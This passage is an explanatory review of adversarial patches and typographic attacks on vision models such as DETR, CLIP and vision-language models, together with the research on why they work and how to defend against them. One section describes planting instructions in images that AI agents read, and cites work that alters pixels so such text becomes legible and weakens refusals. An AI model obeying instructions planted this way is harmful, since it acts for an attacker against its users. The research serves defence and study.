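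Lovisotto and colleagues found more direct evidence in DETR, an object detector that passes a CNN's activations to a transformer. They placed a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture near the top left corner to make the detector miss objects elsewhere. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, and ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch. For the version of DETR with a ResNet-101, the score fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under a standard attack and to 2.1 when they added the attention objective. A patch computed only to capture attention in the transformer's first layer also lowered it to 2.1. For the version with a ResNet-50, using the attention objective alone was less effective, leaving a score of 29.5.

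This result limits the salience explanation. Brown and colleagues expected a patch to leave a detector's other answers unchanged. That can hold for a patch computed for a classifier, but a patch computed against DETR can make it miss objects far from the patch, even though a detector may report as many objects as it finds.

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Corrupting Attention* that many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query reads only a few positions that depend on the query. No key is common to all queries, so one tile cannot capture them all. Attackers have responded with pairs of patches, one of which redirects nearby queries to the other.

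Attention can also fail without any patch. Jayasundara and colleagues changed every pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to notice, and aimed only to disrupt the attention weights of tiles on objects. This lowered DETR's score from 42.1 to 0.97, and that of a detector with deformable attention from 56.8 to 1.44. One version of the attack spread the weights evenly, so attention can fail even when it isn't concentrated on one tile.

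*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) also extends the method to robots controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Its patches are computed to attract more weight from the words that matter for the robot's action, leaving less for the rest of the image.

### Strong signals without an attacker

Ordinary ViTs concentrate attention on a few tiles even without an attack. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), these tiles have unusually large activations and mostly show uninformative background near the edges of a picture. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the large activations to particular units in the network and removes them by editing those units' outputs.

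The effect depends on how information moves between the tiles and the class token. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) reports an experiment that gradually reduced how much the tiles drew on the class token in a large version of DINOv2. The length of the outlying tiles' lists fell by 89%, and the weight the class token gave those tiles fell by 96%.

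An attacker may therefore be exploiting something the model already does. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) found that adversarial attacks seem to use these very large activations in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, though less so in a later version of DeiT. The finding isn't specific to patches, so the link to captured attention is plausible but unproven.

Patches leave unusual traces in ViTs, much as they do in CNNs. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared each tile's list with its usual statistics before the first attention layer and altered the most unusual lists. They report that accuracy under attack rose from 3.6% to 78.8%, close to the 80.5% without a patch. These figures need confirmation, because one of the paper's tables contains an accuracy of 100.3%, and several rows for two different attacks are identical.

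Averaging and attention explain how a strong enough local signal can outweigh the rest of the picture, but not why a pattern a few dozen pixels wide can be stronger evidence for "toaster" than a picture of a real toaster. The calculation by Yu and colleagues shows that a patch that works must produce large activations, but not that such a patch must exist.

Strong responses explain only part of a patch's effect. When the list at every position was limited to 1.1 times the average length, patches still lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.3% to 59.6%. Covering part of the object may account for some of this drop, but clipping doesn't change a list's direction, so the clipped list can still favour "toaster". Training allows such responses because the loss depends only on the training photographs and doesn't directly limit how strongly the network responds to patterns absent from them. This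 doesn't settle whether the patterns in a patch are meaningless noise or exaggerated forms of features the network learned from real toasters.

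## Why can a written word override the object it is attached to?

Brown and colleagues needed a program to design their toaster sticker, but pen and paper are enough to change CLIP's answer. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI, the company that developed CLIP, attached a label reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP classified the apple correctly without the label, but with the label it answered "iPod" with near certainty, according to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. A typographic attack adds written words to a scene so that a model reports what is written.

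The letters "iPod" look nothing like an iPod, so a label with that word can mislead CLIP only if the model has learned to connect the word with the device. This failure therefore doesn't fit the idea that models use surface statistics instead of meaning.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described this connection in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied neurons, each a single filter, in the last convolutional layer of several CLIP models. For each neuron, they collected the photographs that activated it most, generated an image that would activate it strongly, and tested its response to pictures of English words.

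One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the character, and the written word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal. They compared these with a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects faces in photographs, which hardly responded to drawings of faces or to text.

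The idea came from neuroscience. In 2005, researchers reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

Many concepts have no neuron of their own. CLIP uses combinations of neurons to represent most of the people it recognizes. According to OpenAI's announcement of the research, CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron.

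These connections come from CLIP's training, which teaches it to represent pictures similarly when their captions are similar. A photograph of a spider, a cartoon of one and a poster with the word "spider" may all have captions that mention spiders.

### Dollar signs and piggy banks

One CLIP neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Drawing dollar signs over a photo of a dog activates it, and OpenAI reports that this can make the model label the photo "piggy bank".

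A single neuron can have this much influence because a category may depend heavily on only a few neurons. Goh and colleagues built a simplified ImageNet classifier that used an average of three CLIP neurons per category. The correct category was still among its five most probable answers for 56.4% of photographs.

One test measured how often typographic attacks succeed by adding text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, repeating it at the same eight positions in each. The classifier, a linear one trained on CLIP's representations, had classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly without the text. An attack succeeded if the target category became the classifier's most probable answer.

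| Added text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attack in the study succeeded 97% of the time. Goh and colleagues consider this competitive with the adversarial patch, although the two attacks targeted different models. They chose the words for their effect, either by looking for neurons that responded to particular text or by trying short category names, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

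Three of the four texts don't appear in the target category's name, so the classifier can't simply be matching a written word with a label. It also doesn't compare pictures with captions. The text and the object must therefore already overlap in the image representation.

OpenAI describes such errors under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". CLIP's neurons respond to both literal pictures of a thing and symbols of it, which helps CLIP recognize sketches and cartoons but also makes it easy to mislead. Goh and colleagues compare the neurons to topics. Dollar signs on a poodle are related to money, so it is reasonable for a money neuron to respond to them. The error arises when the classifier treats this response as evidence that the picture contains a piggy bank.

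The baseball made the model classify a whale as a shark because its stitching looked like teeth. The dollar signs work by association instead, which is much closer to meaning. Association is still cruder than the link between a word and its definition, since "meow" is associated with Siamese cats but is not another name for them.

### How a word changes the best caption

When CLIP classifies a picture by comparing captions, a written word moves the picture's representation towards captions that mention the same thing. Goh and colleagues approximate the score for a picture and a caption as

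logit = xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where x is the list of neuron activations for the picture, t is the caption's representation, and W is a table of numbers learned in training. The product Wt contains one weight per neuron, so a typed caption has the same role as the weights that an ordinary classifier stores for a category. The score rises when neurons with large weights are active, whether an object or a word activated them.

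Suppose there are only two neurons, one for apples and one for iPods, and leave out W. The caption "a photo of an apple" is (1, 0) and "a photo of an iPod" is (0, 1). A picture of an apple is (3, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the first caption and 0 with the second. An "iPod" label adds 4 to the second entry, so the picture becomes (3, 4), which has length 5. Its cosine is now 3/5 = 0.6 with the apple caption and 4/5 = 0.8 with the iPod caption. The picture matches the iPod caption better, even though the apple neuron is as active as before, because the label changed the direction of the list.

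The softmax can turn a small lead into near certainty. Radford and colleagues let CLIP multiply its cosines by up to 100 before this step. With a factor of 100 and two captions, a cosine lead of 0.05 gives the higher-scoring caption a probability of 99.3%. A high probability for "iPod" therefore doesn't mean that CLIP's representation contains little evidence of the apple.

### Does CLIP mistake the apple for an iPod?

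Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, objected to describing this as a mistake about the object, as in "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod". He argued that CLIP might represent both the apple and its label, and choose "iPod" only because it has to complete a caption with a single category.

The two-neuron example shows how this could happen. A third caption, "an apple with a label saying iPod", might be (1, 1). Its cosine with the labelled apple is 7 / (5 × √2), or 0.99, well above the other two. The image's representation is the same as before, but the new caption matches it better because it describes both the apple and the label.

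Shah later reported that more carefully worded captions greatly reduced such errors. That report was second-hand and gave no figures, but *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives some for Defense-Prefix, a method that learns extra text to insert into every candidate caption and leaves the image part of CLIP unchanged. With one large CLIP model, accuracy on three sets of photographs of labelled objects rose from 54.4% to 62.2%, from 50.6% to 82.8%, and from 61.8% to 71.8%. Since only the captions had changed, the information needed to recognize these objects must already have been in the image representation.

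Hufe and colleagues also wrote a wrong category name on ImageNet photographs and trained two linear classifiers on CLIP's representation after each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the end in every model.

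Shah's objection is therefore largely right about the representation. But "iPod" is still the wrong answer, because a user who asks for one category normally wants the object named. CLIP's training doesn't give objects priority over words, and an internet caption may repeat the text in a picture or describe the things in it. To write fuller captions, the user would also have to anticipate that someone might have added a label.

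In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort (2021) compared written words with the tiny pixel changes of ordinary adversarial examples. He pasted stickers with handwritten category names onto images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. When each sticker had the correct name, CLIP's accuracy on 10,000 pictures rose from 87.37% to 100%. Tiny pixel changes still easily made CLIP choose another category, even when the stickers were correct.

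In one series, a "truck" sticker changed CLIP's answer for a cat to "truck", and pixel changes then made it "dog". Another sticker restored "truck", further pixel changes restored "dog", and so on. Written words evidently have a strong effect on CLIP's answers but no special priority.

Fort also tried changing only the sticker, but this often failed to produce the target category. In one attempt, the changes partly disrupted the word's effect, and the probability assigned to the bird in the photograph rose. This is further evidence that the model still represented the object. Fort showed individual examples without success rates, so they don't establish how often these results occur.

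His comparison also shows where Shah's defence stops applying. An accurate description of the labelled apple could include "iPod", because the word is in the picture. But when invisible changes make a model label a picture of a bird "automobile", even a fuller caption would not make that answer partly right.

### Handwritten notes in front of newer models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors. They include 660 objects and 206 words or phrases, some of which could matter to a self-driving car, such as "no left turn".

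Each photograph has two edited versions. In one, the researchers covered the writing in the note's colour, and in the other they replaced it with the same words in a standard computer font. Comparing the three versions separates the effect of the word from that of the note and the scene.

Researchers tested 99 CLIP-type models by having them choose between two captions, one for the object and one for the written word. They also asked 11 vision-language models, in a multiple-choice question, which of the two the image depicted. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in either test. On average, handwriting lowered the accuracy of the CLIP-type models by 26 percentage points.

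The table shows some of the results. The numbers after LLaVA and Gemma 3 give the size of the model in billions of weights.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwriting | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large ViT | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP, smaller ViT | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 7 | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 13 | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 34 | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
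| Gemma 3, 4 | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12 | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

OpenAI's CLIP did much worse than guessing, so it usually identified the word instead of the object. The three LLaVA models all use this same CLIP model as their image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, yet the largest LLaVA reached 84.9%. A good enough language component can therefore identify the object even when the encoder alone would identify the word, perhaps because LLaVA also uses the representations of individual tiles.

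Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language components make models less vulnerable to written words. The trend is uneven, since LLaVA 13 did no better than LLaVA 7, and the middle Gemma model did worse than the smallest. They also replaced LLaVA's image encoder with one that had been less affected by written words. This did not clearly make the model more robust, and it lowered overall performance.

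Text in a computer font was a reasonable substitute for handwriting. On average, the two versions had the same outcome for about 85% of photographs in the CLIP-type models that did well when the photographs had no writing, and for about 81% in the vision-language models. But computer text was more effective against CLIP-type models, lowering their accuracy by an average of 36 points, so tests that use it may exaggerate the effect of a handwritten note.

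The same ViT design scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten photographs, depending on the collection used to train it. A model trained on an unfiltered version of the CommonPool collection scored 88.7%, while one trained only on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. CLIP probably gives high ratings to pictures that contain words from their captions, so this filter would select examples that train a model to read text. The size of a CLIP-type model had no noticeable relationship with its robustness.

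The study appeared in March 2026, but the newest closed models it tested were GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Its figures may therefore overstate how easily a note misleads the leading models of late 2026.

Another test, RIO-Bench, uses multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies of 70.1% for the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL, 58.2% for the 8-billion-weight version of InternVL3.5, and 48.2% for the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 scored lower, at 65.0% and 53.1%, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Not every error is due to the text, because the questions vary in difficulty.

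### Switching off the parts that read

Researchers can also make CLIP more resistant by removing the parts that pass on written words. Each attention layer in a ViT runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. Hufe and colleagues added text to 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to the tiles containing it. For a few heads in the second half of the network, this share was unusually high. The sharp rise in information about the word came only after these heads.

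Starting with the heads most focused on text, the researchers then stopped each head in turn from contributing to the class token, the extra list of numbers that represents the whole picture. They kept a change if it improved accuracy on photographs with misleading words, and ended the search when accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads.

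A further experiment shows that these heads help cause the errors. Hufe and colleagues varied how much the class token drew on the picture's tiles through the selected heads. The more it drew on them, the more effective the attacks became.

One of these heads also responded strongly to some ordinary ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices. It may therefore be involved when a model uses a watermark as a spurious cue.

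Liu and colleagues proposed a more selective way to find the heads. A head might attend to a tile without taking much information from it, so they combined both factors:

attribution of tile j = aⱼ(Vⱼ − F)

Here aⱼ is the attention that the head gives tile j, and Vⱼ measures how much of a given pattern the tile would pass on. F is the average of V over all tiles, weighted by attention. The result is large when the head attends to a tile that contains more of the pattern than average. Nobody knows in advance which patterns correspond to text, so the researchers tried thousands of random ones in each head and selected the heads whose attributions were unusually concentrated on tiles with text. The search used 1,280 photographs and took less than a minute per model.

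The methods were compared on five CLIP models. The first three test sets in the table contain photographs of real written labels. The fourth contains ImageNet photographs with realistic text added by an image-editing model.

| Average accuracy | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | IN-100-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
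| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

All three defences scored about 81% on ordinary photographs, and Liu and colleagues report that theirs lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their defence beat Dyslexify partly because they gave Dyslexify little data. Hufe and colleagues had used more data and reported scores of 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% for Dyslexify on the first three sets.

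CLIP can thus lose much of its sensitivity to written words and still recognize objects about as well as before. It seems to read words through a partly separate process, whose results end up in the same representation as the objects. The words still have some influence, however. Liu and colleagues reduced the share of RTA-100 photographs that one model classified as the written word from 42.0% to 14.4%.

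A defence against misleading text could help in medicine, where printed annotations on X-rays can already mislead a classifier. Hufe and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Misleading text lowered its accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, and their defence recovered up to 19. They didn't test the defence against attackers who knew about it, arguing that attackers can't optimise written text the way they can optimise pixels. An attacker could still try different words, fonts and sizes.

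The method transfers poorly to vision-language models. Many of them use the representations of all the tiles, so the text can reach the language component even when the class token no longer receives it. Liu and colleagues adapted their defence by setting the entire output of the selected heads to zero. The gains on RIO-Bench averaged only 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points for the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models and at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5, although Liu and colleagues call them substantial.

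### Text that gives instructions

A model can name the wrong object because of nearby text, as when it labels a clock "taxi" because the word is written on a note beside it. A vision-language model can also fail by reading a note correctly and then following the instructions written on it. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues describe this risk in a 2026 post for the technology company Cisco. AI agents read screenshots, web pages and camera images to decide what to click or type, so an attacker could place instructions for them in a picture.

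SCAM doesn't measure this second failure, and a model that avoids the first may not avoid the second. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language components made models less likely to misname objects and better at understanding written text. A model can only follow an instruction it can read, so better reading could make this kind of attack easier unless the model has also learned which text to ignore.

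An attacker can also compensate for text that is hard for a model to read. In Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, researchers took pictures of text that had failed as attacks and slightly changed their pixels so that several models other than the target represented each picture more like the text. This could make the text readable to the target again and, depending on the target's safety training, also weaken its refusal to comply.

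## Is a patch noise, or does it contain features the model rightly learned?

A written word can mislead CLIP because the model has learned what the word refers to. The pattern on the toaster sticker has no obvious connection with toasters, yet classifiers treat it as stronger evidence for "toaster" than a picture of a real one. The pattern might be little more than noise that happens to exploit accidents in a network's weights. It might instead contain real evidence that networks learned to use from photographs and that people don't notice. Or it might work because networks store so many features in so little space that the features interfere with each other. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on tiny changes to whole images, so applying them to patches requires further argument.

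### Useful patterns that people don't notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really help identify objects. Training does not favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

For a task with two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

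E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over photographs x. The feature is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change δ to each photograph:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint stripe pattern measures 2 on average in photographs of cats and −2 in photographs of dogs. The pattern is useful for telling them apart, but an attacker who can shift each measurement by 4 can change the cat average to −2 and the dog average to 2, so that the pattern indicates the wrong animal. If the shape of the ears measures 50 on average for cats and −50 for dogs, the same attack lowers the cat average only to 46. Ilyas and colleagues call useful patterns like the stripes non-robust features.

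To find out whether real photographs contain such features, they ran an experiment in five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a wrong category and made tiny changes to the pixels until the network reported that category.
3. They relabelled the picture with the wrong category, so that to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled.
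4. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

One version of the experiment assigned the wrong categories at random, and the other used a fixed rule that might, for example, label all cats as dogs. The researchers also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into a few broad ones.

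| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gave the lower result, 43.7%, but it is the stronger evidence. A network that learned from the visible animals would call every real cat a dog and score close to zero. The new network must therefore have learned from the tiny changes, and the patterns it learned must also occur in unaltered pictures.

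This would also explain why an attack made for one network often fools others, since networks that learn the same non-robust features should be vulnerable to the same attacks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

Researchers also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. They made new pictures by adjusting the pixels of each one until an adversarially trained network represented it much like an original. Ordinary training on the new pictures then produced a more robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3 on a scale from 0 to 255, the network trained on the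 new pictures kept an accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. With changes of up to 8, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network still reached 61.6%. The training pictures therefore affect how vulnerable a network is, but filtering them this way is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Examples that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published several replies, including *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), which pointed out that the tiny changes might add faint traces of visible features. In the random version, the labels are otherwise unrelated to what the pictures show, so even a trace could help. A simple classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random version, but 6.8% after training on the fixed-rule version, which is worse than guessing. Visible features therefore explain part of the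 result for the random version, but apparently none of the result for the fixed-rule version.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unaltered pictures with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

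In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the result but not the conclusion. If a network labels a horse on a green background "frog", a second network trained on that mistaken label can learn that green suggests a frog, which is often true. What the second network learns from the first must still be useful on new pictures, as the team had claimed.

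The most damaging reply to a broad reading of the theory came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that exploit one network and contain nothing useful to any other. His method minimises

L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, original)

where L is the training loss for a given label. The first term makes the attacked network f report the target category. The second keeps ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, reporting the original one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule.

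| Method | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

His settings differed from the original, so the 23.7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 43.7%. But the two rows clearly differ. The network trained on his examples learned the visible objects under their wrong names and reached 75.9% when he scored it by those names.

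Nakkiran also built a task that he argues has no non-robust features. A network had to tell almost entirely black pictures from almost entirely white ones. He gave a tenth of the training pictures the wrong label and trained the network until it had memorised nearly all the labels. Tiny changes could then reverse its answer for almost every test picture, although a simple classifier could have withstood changes 90 times as large. When he stopped training after one pass through the pictures, the network was robust.

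Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that removing bugs from networks won't remove the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on non-robust features. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that argument. They also support the proposed link between non-robust features and transfer, because his examples didn't fool new networks, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful.

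To estimate how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights. They counted an adversarial example as a bug if it fooled the original network but barely changed the copies' answers. When attackers could change each pixel value by up to 3, about 40% of the successful examples shifted the copies' answers by less than a tenth of what a real change of category would. When attackers could change each value by up to 8, only 0.2% did. Standard attacks thus seem to use shared features whenever they are allowed large enough pixel changes.

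The two kinds also differ in how well they survive small changes to the picture. After random cropping, flipping, slight rotation and recolouring, standard adversarial examples still produced the target category 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually returned to the correct answer.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features predict labels, but argue that a real feature should also be useful to networks trained in other ways. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version with labels and with three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Every method reached at least 79% of its accuracy on the original pictures with robust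 features, but the worst result with non-robust features was 31%. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one training method.

However, they had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, so each of the other methods may have non-robust features of its own. Their result fits the earlier comparison of CLIP with SimCLR, in which the training method affected which cues a model used. It doesn't contradict the finding that non-robust features help to predict labels, and the dispute is partly about which features should be called real.

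### Too many features for the available space

Another explanation starts from how networks store features. If each feature has its own direction in the representation, a representation with 512 entries can hold only 512 features whose directions are at right angles to one another. A network can store more features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well as long as few of the features are active in the same picture.

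Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe its cost with a formula. If feature i has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and the activation aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j from the representation h is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum covers every feature except j. This sum is the interference, and it is zero if all the directions are at right angles.

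Three directions in a plane are enough to show the problem. Let "banana" be (1, 0), "toaster" (0, 1) and "stripes" (−0.6, 0.8).

| Picture | Representation | Reading for "banana" | Reading for "toaster" | Reading for "stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Toaster | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Stripes | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Banana with stripes | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

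When a picture contains only one of the three features, that feature gets the highest reading, so the network makes no mistakes. But a banana with stripes gives the highest reading for "toaster", although the picture contains no part of a toaster. If the network had a third dimension, all three directions could be at right angles, and the reading for "toaster" would stay at zero.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea in small artificial networks that had to represent evidence for more categories than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. They calculated from the weights alone which change to the input should best fool each network. A standard attack then found changes that closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, the attack failed in all 1,000 attempts. Superposition is therefore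 sufficient to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary, and Nakkiran's results with black and white pictures suggest that memorising wrong labels can be enough.

Their account also predicts when attacks transfer. When the training data let networks arrange their features in any way, only 5% of attacks worked on a second network trained from a different random start. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% worked.

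The evidence from real pictures is less clear. The researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores (logits). An attack meant to turn "truck" into "car" also changed the scores of unrelated categories, lowering "horse" and raising "ship". When the narrow layer had only two dimensions for the ten categories, these side effects had a correlation of 0.89 with those predicted from the overlap between categories, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. With five dimensions, the correlation was 0.59 and accuracy was 87.4%. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

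ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries in its representation and only a thousand categories, so the categories don't have to overlap in its last layer. But the model may still store far more than 2,048 features, in that layer or in earlier ones.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made a network more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they had only indirect evidence. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack worked by combining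 many small interferences. A weaker attack raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't alter superposition directly in a real network, so they can't determine how much of the vulnerability it causes. They also think superposition can explain the relabelling experiment. If the tiny changes contain combinations of useful features that interfere with each other, a new network could learn those features from the changes. On this view, Ilyas and colleagues are right about what the changes contain, and superposition explains why they have such a large effect.

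### Patches with recognisable content

Tiny changes to an image look like noise to people, so it is hard to say what a network is responding to. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made patches whose content people can describe. Brown and colleagues had adjusted the colour of each pixel, but Casper and colleagues adjusted numbers inside BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures. The resulting patches covered a sixteenth of the photograph and often looked like objects. To keep the patches from depicting the target category, the researchers could penalise those that a classifier recognised as that category.

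These patches fooled a ResNet-50 more effectively than patches made pixel by pixel under the same conditions, though those conditions included a penalty on fine detail that may have put the pixel method at a disadvantage. Pasting in a real picture of the target category gave that category an average probability of only 0.24%.

The researchers also printed the ten most effective of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The target category received an average probability of 31%, but this varied widely between photographs.

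A recognisable patch might still work because of a hidden pattern in its pixels. To rule this out, Casper and colleagues looked for ordinary pictures that would have the same effect, which they call a copy-and-paste attack. Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had given "bee" a probability of 55% before the change, and it gave "fly" 97% afterwards. A person had correctly predicted this mistake from a description in words, and no program had adjusted the traffic light's pixels to fool the network.

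The published results show that such attacks can work, but not how often they typically do. For most of these attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures. They published results for the six photographs, out of 50, in which the probability of the target category rose most. The earlier tests by Carter and colleagues, with the baseball and other pasted pictures, are a better guide to the success rate because they counted failures as well as successes.

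The effect also depends on the rest of the picture. When Casper and colleagues computed patches to turn traffic lights into flies, the patches looked different from the ones that turned bees into flies. So the network doesn't simply associate coloured circles with flies. The circles may resemble some part of a fly that helps to distinguish it from a bee, or their direction in the network's representation may happen to overlap with the direction for "fly". We can't tell which explanation is right from a description of the failure alone.

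### Which explanation fits visible patches?

The distinction between robust and non-robust features depends on a limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel. A patch has no such limit, so it can include features that people would also recognise. Brown and colleagues noticed that their patch sometimes resembled a toaster. The relabelling experiment therefore doesn't show which features a patch uses, although its broader lesson, that attacks can exploit what a network rightly learned, may still apply.

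The toaster sticker probably exploits more than accidents in one network's weights. Nakkiran's examples hardly ever fooled a second network, and such examples usually stopped working after slight changes to the picture. But the Google patches worked in new photographs, at random positions and angles, and even on a network that the researchers hadn't used to compute them. The patches that Karmon and colleagues computed for a single photograph and position behaved much more like bugs, because they failed when moved by one pixel. How an attacker makes a patch probably affects which weakness it exploits.

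The patch also works far better than a real toaster, and both remaining explanations can account for that. It may contain exaggerated toaster features, such as edges and reflections much stronger than in any photograph, in which case the network learned the right features. Or it may combine many features that have little to do with toasters but overlap with "toaster" in the representation, like the stripes in the plane. The large activations that Yu and colleagues measured fit either explanation.

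Repeating the relabelling experiment with patches would test whether they contain useful features. Researchers would need many different patches for each category, because a new network could otherwise memorise a single sticker. If a network trained only on patched and relabelled photographs could recognise ordinary toasters, the patches must contain something that real toasters share. A failure would be less conclusive, since the network might have learned some peculiarity common to all patches.

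To separate exaggeration from interference, researchers could break down a patch's activations into features, as Gorton and Lewis did, and then switch off every feature that real toasters don't activate. If the answer were still "toaster", the patch would be relying on exaggerated toaster features. If the answer returned to "banana", interference from unrelated features would be the better explanation.

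## Do patches work on real cars and cameras?

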